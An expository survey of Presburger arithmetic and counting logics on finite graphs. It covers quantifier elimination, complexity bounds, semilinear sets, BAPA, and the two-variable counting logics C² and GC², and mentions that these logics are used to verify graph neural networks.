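# Presburger counting logics on graphs and relational structures: what is decidable, and how they are used to verify neural networks

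## Background: arithmetic with addition, finite structures and satisfiability

Presburger counting logics are formal languages for describing finite graphs and other finite relational structures. Unlike ordinary first-order logic, they can count elements and compare the counts using linear arithmetic. For example, a formula can say "this node has twice as many green neighbours as red ones" or "the graph has more red nodes than green ones". The logics are named after Mojżesz Presburger, who showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers in which addition is the only operation. The main problem for these logics is satisfiability, which asks whether some finite structure makes a given formula true. Some of the logics have an algorithm that solves this problem, while for others no such algorithm can exist. Often a small change in which counts may appear together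 determines whether there is one.

Since about 2020, researchers have also used these logics to describe what graph neural networks (GNNs) compute. A GNN keeps a vector at each node of a graph and updates it layer by layer from the sum of the neighbours' vectors. With such a description, a question about all possible input graphs, such as whether any of them triggers a certain output, becomes a satisfiability question.

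### Presburger's theorem

Presburger arithmetic is the first-order theory of the integers, or of the natural numbers, with addition and order. A formula combines linear equations and inequalities by "and" (∧), "or" and "not", and it may quantify over numbers with ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every"). It may contain 3x, which is short for x + x + x, but never the product x·y of two variables. That leaves more than one might expect. Haase (2018), in *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic*, gives the coin problem of Frobenius as an example. For coins of 3 and 5 units, the largest amount that nobody can pay exactly is the smallest natural number f for which

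∀n (f < n → ∃a ∃b n = 3a + 5b)

holds, and that is 7.

The logician Alfred Tarski asked Presburger whether a certain list of axioms for addition is complete, meaning that the axioms prove or refute every sentence of the language. Presburger proved that it is and presented the result at a congress in Warsaw in September 1929. His proof is constructive, as Stansifer (1984) remarks in *Presburger's Article on Integer Arithmetic*, so it also gives a decision procedure.

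The method is quantifier elimination, which removes the quantifiers one at a time, innermost first, replacing each formula ∃x φ with an equivalent formula without x. (A universal quantifier ∀x means "not ∃x not".) A sentence has no free variables, so removing all its quantifiers leaves a combination of statements about particular numbers, such as 0 < 5 or "3 divides 7", that can be checked directly.

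Take the formula

∃x (y < 3x ∧ 3x < z),

which is true of y and z when some multiple of 3 lies strictly between them. Multiples of 3 are three apart, so exactly one of y+1, y+2 and y+3 is a multiple of 3, and it is the smallest one above y. If any multiple of 3 fits below z, this one does. The formula is therefore equivalent to

for some i in {1, 2, 3}: 3 divides y+i, and y+i < z.

The formula no longer contains x, but it now has three cases and a new kind of condition, divisibility by a fixed number. Presburger had to add these conditions to the language. Haase explains that x cannot be removed from ∃x (y = 2x) without them, because no combination of linear inequalities defines the even numbers.

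We can now use the example to decide the sentence "for every y, there is a multiple of 3 strictly between y and y+4". Substituting y+4 for z makes the inequality y+i < z true for all three values of i, so only the condition "3 divides y+1, y+2 or y+3" remains. This condition depends only on the remainder of y after division by 3, so it is enough to check y = 0, 1 and 2. It holds in all three cases, so the sentence is true. If we replace y+4 with y+3, the inequality fails for i = 3, which leaves "3 divides y+1 or y+2". The new sentence is false because this condition fails for y = 0, as no multiple of 3 lies strictly between 0 and 3.

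The general step needs more bookkeeping. Suppose one condition bounds 3x from below and another bounds 2x from above. Multiplying the first by 2 and the second by 3 turns both into bounds on 6x. One then writes w for 6x and adds the condition that 6 divides w. If w has several lower bounds, which one is largest depends on the other variables, so the new formula needs a separate case for each of the next few numbers above each lower bound. David Cooper published this version in 1972. Presburger's own proof dealt with equations, negated equations and congruences, two at a time, and mentioned order only in an addendum. Presburger's procedure was practical enough for Martin Davis to program it in 1954 on a machine with 1,024 words of memory.

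### Why multiplication ends decidability

Presburger saw that his method would not extend to multiplication. At the end of the paper, which Stansifer translates, he observes that adding a multiplication sign would make it possible to state individual cases of Fermat's last theorem, and a decision procedure would have to settle every one of them. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no decision procedure exists for arithmetic with both addition and multiplication.

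Arithmetic with both addition and multiplication is undecidable because the two operations suffice to code a finite sequence of numbers as a few numbers. A formula can then describe the complete run of a computer program, so an algorithm that decided the truth of such formulas would also decide which programs halt. Addition with squaring is also undecidable, because multiplication can be defined from 2xy = (x+y)² − x² − y². Arithmetic with addition and multiplication remains undecidable even when formulas are restricted to existential quantifiers, by the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Some weaker extensions of arithmetic with addition are decidable, for instance by a predicate for the powers of one fixed number, as Nieuwveld (2026) recounts in *On existential Büchi arithmetic in two coprime bases*.

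The main danger for counting logics is that their formulas may be able to express multiplication even when the language has no symbol for it. If formulas can add counts and force one count to equal the product of two others, then satisfiability is undecidable, as it is for arithmetic with addition and multiplication.

### What a decision costs

Complexity classes group problems by the time or memory that an algorithm needs, measured against the length n of the input. Five of them recur in this subject:

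- P contains the problems that an algorithm solves in polynomial time, that is, in at most n^k steps for some fixed k (up to a constant factor).
- NP, nondeterministic polynomial time, contains the problems for which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm solves with polynomially much memory, however long it runs.
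- EXP contains the problems that an algorithm solves in exponential time, at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.
- NEXP is the exponential version of NP: every "yes" has a certificate of at most exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time.

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it efficiently. A NEXP-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

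Full Presburger arithmetic lies beyond all five. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every decision procedure, even a nondeterministic one, needs at least doubly exponential time, on the order of 2^(2^(cn)) for some constant c. Derek Oppen showed that Cooper's elimination procedure runs in triply exponential time. Chistikov (2026), in *Three views on Presburger arithmetic*, adds that geometric procedures and procedures built on finite automata reach the same bound.

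The proof of the lower bound uses short formulas to define huge numbers. Let F₀(x,y) be the formula x = 2y, and let Fₙ₊₁(x,y) be "there is a z with Fₙ(x,z) and Fₙ(z,y)". Each step squares the factor, so Fₙ(x,y) means x = 2^(2^n)·y. But this definition uses Fₙ twice, so the formula also doubles in length at every step. Fischer and Rabin therefore used an equivalent definition in which Fₙ appears only once: there is a z such that for all u and v, if (u,v) is (x,z) or (z,y), then Fₙ(u,v). With this definition, the length grows only in proportion to n.

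Every round of the trick adds another switch from ∃ to ∀, and Haase warns that the high lower bounds depend on an unlimited number of such switches. With only existential quantifiers, the problem is NP-complete and is essentially integer programming, the search for a whole-number solution to a system of linear inequalities. If such a system has a solution, it has one that can be written with polynomially many digits, and this solution serves as the certificate. For a fixed number of variables, the existential problem is in P. *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic* (2024) gives a method for eliminating a whole block of existential quantifiers in singly exponential time, correcting an earlier claim to the contrary.

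The existential fragment of Presburger arithmetic matters most for graphs, because a common way to decide a counting logic is to translate its formulas into existential Presburger formulas about how many elements of each kind a structure contains. When the translated formula is exponentially long, an NP procedure for the existential fragment gives a NEXP procedure for the counting logic.

### Semilinear sets

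Presburger formulas also have a geometric description. A linear set consists of all vectors

b + i₁p₁ + … + iₖpₖ, with i₁, …, iₖ natural numbers,

where b, the base vector, and p₁, …, pₖ, the period vectors, are fixed vectors of whole numbers. A semilinear set is a finite union of linear sets. The amounts that one can pay with coins of 3 and 5 units form a linear set in one dimension, with base 0 and periods 3 and 5.

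The pairs (m,n) of natural numbers with n ≤ m form a linear set with base (0,0) and periods (1,0) and (1,1), since (m,n) = (m−n)(1,0) + n(1,1). The pairs with n = m² do not form a semilinear set, which is a finite union of linear sets. A linear set with base b and a non-zero period p contains b, b+p and b+2p, which are three different points on a straight line. A straight line meets a parabola in at most two points, so a linear set contained in the parabola n = m² has no non-zero period and is a single point. A finite union of such sets is finite, but infinitely many pairs satisfy n = m².

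Seymour Ginsburg and Edwin Spanier proved in the mid-1960s that the semilinear sets are exactly the sets that Presburger formulas define. One direction is immediate, because "there are i₁, …, iₖ such that the vector equals b + i₁p₁ + … + iₖpₖ" is itself a Presburger formula. For the converse, Haase starts from quantifier elimination, which leaves only linear inequalities and divisibility conditions. If a system of linear equations has right-hand side zero, the sum of two solutions is again a solution, and every solution in natural numbers is a sum of minimal non-zero ones. There are finitely many minimal solutions by Dickson's lemma, and they serve as the period vectors. A non-zero right-hand side adds finitely many base vectors. An inequality becomes an equation with one more variable. For example, n ≤ m becomes n + s = m, whose minimal non-zero solutions (m,n,s) are (1,0,1) and (1,1,0),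 and dropping s gives the two periods of the example above. Divisibility conditions repeat with a fixed period, so they also define semilinear sets. The last step is to show that the intersection of two semilinear sets is semilinear, which reduces to solving one more system of equations.

Finkel and Leroux (2026), in *Extending the Ginsburg-Spanier Theorem to Functions and Mixed Arithmetic*, derive the corresponding result for functions, which are definable in Presburger arithmetic exactly when they are piecewise linear with finitely many definable pieces. For example, squaring is not definable, but halving and rounding down is, with one piece for the even numbers and one for the odd.

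This matters for graphs because each sentence about graphs has a set of possible counts, called its cardinality spectrum. An example is the set of all pairs (m,n) such that some finite model of the sentence has m green and n red nodes. If the spectrum is semilinear and an algorithm can compute its base and period vectors from the sentence, then it is easy to check whether the sentence is satisfiable, and whether it remains satisfiable under any further linear condition on the counts. This method does not work for a spectrum like n = m², which is not semilinear.

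### Finite structures and types

A finite structure is a non-empty finite set of elements with unary predicates and binary relations. We can picture the predicates as colours and the relations as kinds of edges. A graph is a finite structure with a single binary relation E. Edges have a direction and no element has an edge to itself, as in *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* (Benedikt, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

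A small example has four elements, a, b, c and d. Elements b and c are green, d is red, and a has no colour. Edges run from a to each of b, c and d, and from d back to a.

The 1-type of an element specifies which colours it has and which it lacks. With two colours there are four 1-types. Elements b and c share the 1-type "green, not red", d has "red, not green", a has neither colour, and no element has both. The 2-type of a pair of different elements specifies which edge relations hold between them in each direction. With one relation there are also four 2-types. The pair (a,b) has an edge forwards only, (b,a) has one backwards only, (a,d) has edges both ways, and (b,c) has no edge, which is called the null 2-type. In general, n colours give 2ⁿ 1-types and m relations give 4ᵐ 2-types, and many of the exponentials in later complexity results come from these counts.

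A sentence is satisfiable if some finite structure makes it true. The sentence "Every node has an edge to a green node, and green nodes have no outgoing edges" is unsatisfiable because any node would need an edge to a green node, and that green node would need an outgoing edge, which it cannot have.

Some sentences are satisfiable only in infinite structures. One example is "every node has exactly one outgoing edge and at most one incoming edge, and some node has no incoming edge". The natural numbers satisfy it, with an edge from each number to the next. No finite graph does, because in a graph with k nodes, counting the edges by where they start gives k, while counting them by where they end gives at most k−1. Benedikt and colleagues also give a simpler reason to require finite structures in logics that compare counts: the counts are then ordinary integers, so the arithmetic makes sense.

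### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and two ways around it

In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm decides, for every first-order sentence, whether it has a finite model. This holds even for sentences that use only colours and a single binary relation. The proof encodes a halting run of a Turing machine as a finite table, with a row for each step and a column for each tape cell. For every machine, one can write a first-order sentence whose finite models are such tables, so the sentence has a finite model exactly when the machine halts.

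A computer can list all finite structures in order of size and test the sentence on each, so it will eventually find a finite model if one exists. But no algorithm can determine in general that a sentence has no finite model. This is a problem for verification, which usually aims to prove that no bad input exists.

One of two classical remedies is to allow only two variables. A formula can reuse them, so ∃y (E(x,y) ∧ ∃x (E(y,x) ∧ ∃y E(x,y))) still expresses "a path of three edges starts at x". But describing a table requires that going right and then down leads to the same entry as going down and then right, and two variables are too few to state this directly. Michael Mortimer proved in 1975 that every satisfiable two-variable sentence has a finite model. Later work showed that it always has one of exponential size, which puts satisfiability for two-variable sentences in NEXP.

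The other remedy, from the 1990s, is to guard the quantifiers. A guarded formula can quantify only over elements that some relation links to the elements already under discussion, as in ∃y (E(x,y) ∧ φ). Unfolding a graph along its edges into a tree-like structure preserves the truth value of these formulas, and tree-like structures are much easier to search than arbitrary graphs.

Neither remedy provides real counting. With enough variables, first-order logic can express "at least k green neighbours" for any fixed number k, but it cannot express "as many green neighbours as red ones".

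### Presburger quantifiers

A Presburger quantifier fills the gap. Write #y[φ(x,y)] for the number of elements y that satisfy φ(x,y). A Presburger quantifier is then a condition on x of the form

λ₁·#y[φ₁(x,y)] + … + λₖ·#y[φₖ(x,y)] ⊛ δ,

where λ₁, …, λₖ and δ are fixed integers and ⊛ is one of =, ≠, ≤, ≥, < and >. The ordinary quantifier ∃y φ is the special case #y[φ] ≥ 1. The formulas inside the brackets may contain Presburger quantifiers of their own, so one can count the neighbours that themselves have more red neighbours than green ones.

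The quantifier is local if every count ranges over neighbours of x, which means that each formula in brackets includes an edge E(x,y) or E(y,x). "x has edges to twice as many green nodes as red ones" is local:

#y[E(x,y) ∧ Green(y)] − 2·#y[E(x,y) ∧ Red(y)] = 0.

In the small graph above it holds at a, which has edges to two green nodes and one red node. It also holds at b, c and d, but only because they have no edges to coloured nodes, so both sides equal 0. Adding the condition #y[E(x,y) ∧ Green(y)] ≥ 1 excludes such cases.

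The quantifier is global if every count ranges over the whole structure and does not depend on x. "At least twice as many nodes are green as red" is global:

#y[Green(y)] − 2·#y[Red(y)] ≥ 0.

It is true in the small graph, which has two green nodes and one red node, so by convention it holds at every node.

The general definition permits much more than these two forms. For example, the inequality 2·#y[E(x,y)] − #y[y = y] > 0 compares a local count with a global one, and is true when x has edges to more than half of all nodes. Another formula might count the nodes that are not neighbours of x. Both use only addition and comparison, which Presburger showed how to decide for plain numbers in 1929. On graphs, however, the numbers are tied to edges, and edges can carry information from one count to another. Whether satisfiability is decidable depends on which counts a formula may compare.

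## 1959 to 2018: counting sets when there are no edges

Counting is easiest in a structure that has colours but no edges. Each colour defines a set of elements, and a counting formula relates the sizes of these sets. The standard logic for this case is BAPA (Boolean algebra with Presburger arithmetic).

BAPA has variables for sets and variables for integers. The set variables A, B, C, … stand for subsets of a finite universe U, and union (∪), intersection (∩) and complement (ᶜ) build further sets from them. The size |S| of any such set S can be used as an integer term in Presburger arithmetic. An atomic formula can compare two sets, as in A ⊆ B, compare two linear expressions, as in |A ∩ B| < 2·|C| + k, or require that a fixed integer divides a linear expression. The full logic has quantifiers over both sets and integers. A quantifier-free formula is satisfiable if some choice of sets and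 integers makes it true.

### From equal size to addition

Boolean algebra alone can compare a size with a fixed number, as in |A| ≥ 3, but it cannot express |A| = |B|. Feferman and Vaught (1959), in *The first order properties of products of algebraic systems*, studied the logic that results from adding this one relation, and proved it decidable. Equal size turns out to be enough to define addition. The equation |A| + |B| = |C| holds exactly when C splits into two disjoint parts, one as large as A and the other as large as B:

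∃X ∃Y (X ∩ Y = ∅ ∧ X ∪ Y = C ∧ |X| = |A| ∧ |Y| = |B|).

Sets can thus represent numbers, and the rest of Presburger arithmetic follows. For this reason, *An Algorithm for Deciding BAPA* (Kuncak, Nguyen and Rinard, 2005) credits Feferman and Vaught with the decidability of BAPA. The result was evidently not well known, because only a year earlier *The First-Order Theory of Sets with Cardinality Constraints is Decidable* (Kuncak and Rinard, 2004) had refuted a recent conjecture that BAPA is undecidable.

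### Venn regions

Suppose that |A| = 5, |B| = 4 and |A ∪ B| = 7. The two sets cut the universe into four regions, as in a Venn diagram. Write s₁₁ for the number of elements in both sets, s₁₀ for those in A only, s₀₁ for those in B only and s₀₀ for those in neither. Every size in the formula is a sum of region sizes, so the three conditions become

s₁₁ + s₁₀ = 5,
s₁₁ + s₀₁ = 4,
s₁₁ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ = 7.

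Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₀₁ = 2. The second then gives s₁₁ = 2, and the first gives s₁₀ = 3. The conditions therefore force |A ∩ B| = 2, while s₀₀ can be any natural number. A decision procedure can prove that |A ∩ B| = 2 by adding |A ∩ B| ≠ 2 to the formula and finding that the new system has no solution.

Conversely, every solution in natural numbers yields a model in which each region has the number of elements the solution gives it. If |A ∪ B| were 10 instead of 7, the equations would give s₁₁ = −1, so no such sets would exist.

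If we read each set as a colour, each Venn region contains exactly the elements of one 1-type. For a quantifier-free formula, the method therefore replaces a question about structures with a system of linear conditions on the number of elements of each 1-type.

### Quantifiers over sets

To handle quantifiers over sets, Kuncak, Nguyen and Rinard use a fact about disjoint finite sets b₁, …, bₙ. There is a set Y that contains exactly kᵢ elements of each bᵢ and leaves out exactly lᵢ if and only if |bᵢ| = kᵢ + lᵢ for every i. The condition is clearly necessary, and it is sufficient because the bᵢ are disjoint, so we can choose kᵢ elements from each one separately and let Y be the union of the choices.

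For example, the formula ∃B (|A ∩ B| = |A ∩ Bᶜ|) expresses that A splits into two halves of equal size. By the observation, it is equivalent to

∃k ∃l (|A| = k + l ∧ k = l),

where k and l are natural numbers, and this holds exactly when |A| is even. A quantifier over sets has become a pair of quantifiers over numbers.

The procedure repeats this step from the innermost quantifier outwards. With n set variables it starts from 2ⁿ regions, and removing each variable merges the regions in pairs until only U is left. Any procedure for Presburger arithmetic can then decide the resulting sentence about |U|. Since the translation does not change the arithmetic, sets can also be added to any decidable extension of Presburger arithmetic without losing decidability.

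The Presburger sentence can be exponentially longer than the original, but the memory bound stays doubly exponential because the number m of switches between ∃ and ∀ does not change. A Presburger sentence of length n with m switches needs memory of at most 2^(n^(O(m))), and replacing n with a length exponential in n gives 2^(2^(O(mn))). Kuncak, Nguyen and Rinard (2006), in *Deciding Boolean Algebra with Presburger Arithmetic*, sharpened the analysis and showed that the complexity of BAPA matches that of Presburger arithmetic.

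### Proving that a size field is correct

Program verification motivated this work. Many data structures store their size in an integer field so that a program doesn't have to count the elements each time. The field is useful only if size = |content| always holds, where content is the set of stored elements.

Take a procedure that inserts a new element and adds 1 to the field. Let e be the set whose only member is the new element, and mark values after the insertion with a prime. The verifier must prove that if

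|e| = 1, |e ∩ content| = 0, size = |content|, content′ = content ∪ e and size′ = size + 1,

then size′ = |content′|. In terms of regions, no element lies in both e and content, one lies in e only, and size elements lie in content only. Hence |content′| = 0 + 1 + size = size′. Without the assumption |e ∩ content| = 0, the claim is false: inserting an element that is already present increases the field but not the set.

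Set sizes also help prove that a program terminates. If a loop removes one element from a set on every pass, the size of the set is a natural number that decreases on every pass, so the loop must end.

Kuncak and colleagues built their procedure into Jahob, a system for verifying Java programs. The automatic prover Simplify could handle some formulas about sets alone or integers alone, but not formulas that related the size of a combined set to the sizes of its parts. The interactive prover Isabelle could prove these, but a user had to supply auxiliary lemmas. The BAPA procedure proved them automatically, in fractions of a second for up to four set variables and in less than ten seconds for five, but it ran out of memory with more than five. The insertion example has three set variables (e, content and content′), and its translation introduces 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 integer variables, while a formula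 with six set variables would need 126.

### Why most regions can be empty

Every additional set doubles the number of regions, so a certificate that lists the size of every region is exponentially long in the number of sets. *Towards Efficient Satisfiability Checking for Boolean Algebra with Presburger Arithmetic* (Kuncak and Rinard, 2007) gives the example of ten sets in a universe of 100 elements, where each set has 20 elements and the union of any two has 30. The formula has 56 equations, but there are 1,024 regions.

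Listing the members of each set is no better in general. It takes 100 bits per set here, although the number 100 takes only seven bits to write in the formula. Banning large constants does not keep the sets small, because the equations k₁ = 1, k₂ = k₁ + k₁, k₃ = k₂ + k₂ and so on force set sizes exponential in the length of the formula. Either kind of certificate therefore shows only that quantifier-free BAPA is in NEXP.

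The way out is a theorem about sparse solutions, that is, solutions in which most variables are zero. Eisenbrand and Shmonin (2005), in *Carathéodory Bounds for Integer Cones*, considered systems of d linear equations whose coefficients have absolute value at most M. If such a system has a solution in natural numbers, then it has one with at most

2d·log₂(4dM)

non-zero variables, however many variables the system contains.

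*Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2025) gives the full proof, which is a counting argument. Suppose that a solution has n non-zero variables and that n exceeds the bound. The coefficients of each variable form a column of d integers, and there are 2ⁿ ways to select some of the n columns. The sum of the selected columns has d entries, each between −nM and nM, so at most (2nM + 1)^d different sums are possible. Because n exceeds the bound, 2ⁿ is larger than this number, so two different selections must have the same sum. Removing the columns they share leaves two disjoint selections P and Q, still with equal sums, and we may assume that P is not empty. Lowering every variable in P by 1 and raising every variable in Q by 1 preserves all the equations. Repeating this eventually brings some variable in P to zero, which leaves a solution with fewer non-zero variables.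 The same argument can be repeated until the number of non-zero variables is within the bound.

In the equations for Venn regions, every coefficient is 0 or 1, so M = 1, and d is the number of set expressions whose sizes appear in the formula. For ten sets, the bound is 874 of the 1,024 regions, so the saving is small. The corresponding formula for twenty sets has 211 equations and more than a million regions, but about 4,100 regions are enough.

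It remains to bound the size of each region. Christos Papadimitriou did this for integer programming in 1981. In the form that Lu and Tan (2022), in *On Two-Variable Guarded Fragment Logic with Expressive Local Presburger Constraints*, give, the theorem concerns a system of t linear constraints in which the largest number is M. If the system has a solution in natural numbers, then it has one in which every variable is at most

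c₁·t·(tM)^(c₂t),

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. This value can be exponentially large, but one can write it with a number of digits roughly proportional to t·log(tM). The two theorems combine easily: first make the solution sparse, then delete the variables that are zero and apply Papadimitriou's bound to the rest.

A satisfiable quantifier-free BAPA formula therefore has a short certificate, which lists polynomially many regions and their sizes, each of polynomial length. Satisfiability is thus in NP, and it is NP-complete because the logic contains propositional logic. Kuncak and Rinard point out that, by the same bound, no formula of polynomial length can express that all 2ⁿ regions of n sets are non-empty.

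They also improved the bound for coefficients 0 and 1. The number of non-zero variables need not exceed the largest n with 2ⁿ ≤ (n+1)^d, which is 502 in the example with ten sets. For up to three equations, d non-zero variables are always enough, but some systems of four equations need five.

In practice, the new method helped to find counterexamples to false formulas but not to prove true ones. The program looks for a counterexample with at most one non-empty region, then at most two, and so on, until it finds one or reaches the bound. On a formula about the number of objects that a recursive function allocates, deliberately altered to be false, it found a counterexample with three regions in 0.8 seconds, while the older method had not finished after 100 seconds. But on a true formula about inserting three new objects into a container, the older method took 13.6 seconds and the new one more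 than 100. Short certificates do not help with proofs, because the program must still rule out all counterexamples up to the bound. These timings are from 2007, using the solver CVC3.

### One-variable logic

Bednarczyk (2018), in *One-Variable Logic Meets Presburger Arithmetic*, reached the same complexity from first-order logic. His logic P₁ has colours, a single variable x and Presburger quantifiers. With only one variable, all the quantifiers are global. For example, "most elements are green" becomes

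#x[Green(x)] − #x[¬Green(x)] ≥ 1.

P₁ also allows congruences, such as "the number of green elements is even", and counts may occur inside other counts. This nesting adds little, because a global condition has the same truth value at every element. An algorithm can guess the value of an inner condition, replace the condition with "true" or "false", and check the guess as a separate requirement. This leaves a list of linear conditions and congruences on the numbers of elements of each 1-type. A congruence such as t ≡ 2 (mod 5) becomes the equation t = 2 + 5y with a new unknown y.

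The system has exponentially many unknowns, one for each 1-type, and its coefficients may be exponentially large because numbers in the formula are written in binary. But the sparse-solution bound grows only with the logarithm of the coefficients, so polynomially many non-zero unknowns still suffice. Satisfiability for P₁ is therefore NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic. The result covers several earlier one-variable logics that compare a count with a fixed number, count modulo a fixed number, or test whether two counts are equal. Erich Grädel, Martin Otto and Eric Rosen stated in 1999 that the logic with equal counts is decidable, but gave no proof or complexity bound.

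Bednarczyk learned of quantifier-free BAPA only late in his work. He considers P₁ more elegant and its proof easier to follow, though the two logics express similar properties. Both proofs rely on sparse solutions and on the absence of edges. As Bednarczyk observes, P₁ cannot express any connection between two different elements, so the number of elements of each 1-type determines a structure up to renaming its elements.

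BAPA and P₁ cannot describe edges, which a verifier may need even for a simple data structure. The insertion example took the set content as given. If the program stores its elements in a linked list, content is the set of elements that a chain of pointers reaches, and pointers are edges. The two logics also cannot express "every green node has an edge to exactly two red nodes". Deciding whether a sentence with such conditions is satisfiable means finding suitable numbers of green and red nodes and also showing that the required edges can exist between them.

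## 1997 to 2025: counts compared with fixed numbers

The simplest way to count along edges is to compare each count with a fixed number. The logic C² is two-variable first-order logic with the additional quantifiers ∃≥k, ∃≤k and ∃=k, which mean "there are at least k", "at most k" and "exactly k". It can express the condition that was out of reach for BAPA and P₁, "every green node has an edge to exactly two red nodes":

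∀x (Green(x) → ∃=2 y (E(x,y) ∧ Red(y))).

C² can also count over the whole structure, as in "exactly five nodes are green", and count the nodes that are not neighbours of x. But it can compare a count only with a fixed number written in the formula, so it cannot express "x has as many green neighbours as red ones".

In GC², the guarded part of C², a counting quantifier must include an edge between x and y, as the one above does. The ordinary quantifiers ∃ and ∀ need such an edge only if the formula after them has two free variables. "Exactly five nodes are green" is therefore not a GC² sentence, and no GC² sentence is equivalent to it. Adding a second copy of a structure, with no edges between the copies, leaves every count along edges unchanged. Any GC² sentence that was true therefore remains true, but the number of green nodes doubles.

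### Sentences with only infinite models

Every satisfiable sentence of plain two-variable logic has a finite model. Counting destroys this property, even with guards. GC² can express the earlier example of a sentence that only infinite graphs satisfy:

∀x ∃=1 y E(x,y) ∧ ∀x ∃≤1 y E(y,x) ∧ ∃x ¬∃y E(y,x).

The edges form a function that is injective, since no two nodes have an edge to the same node, but not surjective, since one node has no incoming edge.

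The contradiction in the finite case can be written as linear conditions. Let p be the number of nodes with an incoming edge and q the number without. Counting the edges by their starts gives p + q, and counting them by their ends gives p, so p + q = p. Since q ≥ 1, no natural numbers satisfy this, but there is a solution if p may be infinite. Pratt-Hartmann (2005), in *Complexity of the Two-Variable Fragment with (Binary Coded) Counting Quantifiers*, translates a sentence into such linear conditions. He looks for a solution in the natural numbers to decide whether the sentence has a finite model, and also allows infinity as a value to decide whether it has any model.

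### From decidability to exact complexity

In 1997, Erich Grädel, Martin Otto and Eric Rosen proved that satisfiability for C² is decidable, as did Leszek Pacholski, Wiesław Szwast and Lidia Tendera independently. The second group also showed that the problem is in NEXP if numbers are written in unary, so that a number k in a quantifier adds k symbols to the formula. In binary, one million takes only 20 digits, so a bound that is exponential in the unary length can be doubly exponential in the binary length. Pratt-Hartmann later proved that satisfiability and finite satisfiability are both in NEXP even with numbers in binary. Neither bound can be improved, because two-variable logic is NEXP-hard even without counting, since its sentences can describe exponentially large grids.

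GC² is easier to decide. In 2004 Yevgeny Kazakov translated it into the guarded fragment with three variables, which, according to *Querying the Guarded Fragment* (2013), showed that satisfiability over all structures is EXP-complete. The translation could not settle the finite case because it can turn a sentence with no finite model into one that has a finite model. This happens to the sentence about the injective function, since every satisfiable sentence of the guarded fragment has a finite model. Pratt-Hartmann's *Complexity of the Guarded Two-Variable Fragment with Counting Quantifiers* (2007) proved that finite satisfiability is also in EXP. According to *Data-Complexity of the Two-Variable Fragment with Counting Quantifiers* (2008), adding a name for a single element makes both problems NEXP-complete. A name picks out exactly one element, which GC² cannot do without names.

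### Normal form and rare types

The proof for C² begins by rewriting the sentence in a normal form with three parts:

∀x α(x) ∧ ∀x ∀y (x ≠ y → β(x,y)) ∧ for each h from 1 to m: ∀x ∃=C_h y (F_h(x,y) ∧ x ≠ y).

Here α and β contain no quantifiers, and F₁, …, F_m are binary relations. The first part restricts the 1-types, and the second restricts the 2-types between them. Only the third part involves counting. It requires every element to have exactly C_h outgoing F_h-edges for each h.

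For the sentence about green and red nodes, we introduce a relation F and require every node to have exactly two outgoing F-edges. The second part then states that if x is green, F(x,y) holds exactly when y is a red node that x has an edge to. Nodes that are not green also need two F-edges, but these may go anywhere, which is always possible if the structure has at least three elements. In general, the normal form is equivalent only for structures with more elements than the largest C_h, and an algorithm checks the smaller structures separately.

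The F_h-edges are called counted edges here, and K is the sum C₁ + … + C_m. Every element has outgoing counted edges to at most K others, which limits how many elements can have certain 1-types. Pratt-Hartmann calls the 1-types π and π′ a noisy pair if β requires a counted edge, in at least one direction, between any two elements with these types. If p elements have type π and q have type π′, there are pq pairs to join, but these elements have at most (p+q)K outgoing counted edges. If p and q were both greater than 2K, then qK and pK would each be less than pq/2, so there would be too few edges. At least one of the two types therefore occurs at most 2K times. If π and π′ are the same type, the p(p−1)/2 pairs need at least one edge each and there are at most pK edges, so p ≤ 2K + 1.

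For example, if every node has exactly three outgoing edges and an edge joins each pair of green nodes, there can be at most seven green nodes. Seven are possible when they form a circle and each has edges to the next three.

A type that is in no noisy pair has no such limit, because any two of its elements can be left without a counted edge between them. Pratt-Hartmann sharpens this distinction by adding colours so that every 1-type occurs either at most once or more than Z times, for a suitable threshold Z. If a 1-type occurs between 2 and Z times, he gives each of its elements a different combination of the new colours, and therefore its own 1-type. This takes about log Z colours.

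### From types to linear inequalities

Counting the elements of each 1-type was enough for structures without edges, but structures with edges need a finer classification, by star-type. An element's star-type consists of its 1-type and, for each 2-type with an outgoing counted edge, the number of other elements with which it forms that 2-type. The unknowns of the linear system are the numbers of elements of each star-type.

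The system requires the edges to fit together. If two elements have counted edges in both directions, the pair appears in both elements' lists, so the totals from the two ends must agree. If an element has three counted edges to red nodes, there must be at least three red nodes. Each 1-type must occur either at most once or more than Z times, and in each noisy pair, one of the types must occur at most once. Further conditions apply to the 1-types that occur exactly once.

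Every finite model with the extra colours satisfies these conditions. Conversely, to build a model from a solution, one first creates the required number of elements of each star-type and matches up the pairs with counted edges in both directions. The one-way edges come next, and an edge from a to b might conflict with one already drawn from b to a. To avoid this, Pratt-Hartmann divides each large type into three groups, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and draws one-way edges only from group 0 to group 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 0. This rule also applies between different types, so no pair gets one-way edges in both directions. The threshold Z guarantees that each group has enough elements. All remaining pairs get a 2-type without counted edges, which is possible because they do not belong to a noisy pair.

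Some formulas have only very large models. For example, a formula can use n colours to write a level between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1 in binary at each node. It can then require that some node has level 0, that edges lead only from one level to the next, that every node before the last level has exactly two outgoing edges, and that no node has more than one incoming edge. The number of nodes at least doubles from each level to the next, so a model has at least 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 nodes, which is more than four billion for five colours. Grädel, Otto and Rosen had already shown that smallest models can have doubly exponential size, and Pratt-Hartmann proved that they never need to be larger.

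A NEXP algorithm has no time to write down such a model, but it can write down the solution of the linear system. A doubly exponential number has only exponentially many digits. The other difficulty is that there are doubly exponentially many star-types. Pratt-Hartmann shows that by exchanging edges between elements of the same 1-type, one can turn any model with the extra colours into one with at most

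4^s · (16^s + 1) · (C + 1)^(sm)

different star-types, where s is the number of predicates, m the number of counted relations and C the largest of the numbers C_h. This is only exponential in the length of the sentence, even when C itself is exponential. The certificate is therefore a list of exponentially many star-types and how often each occurs.

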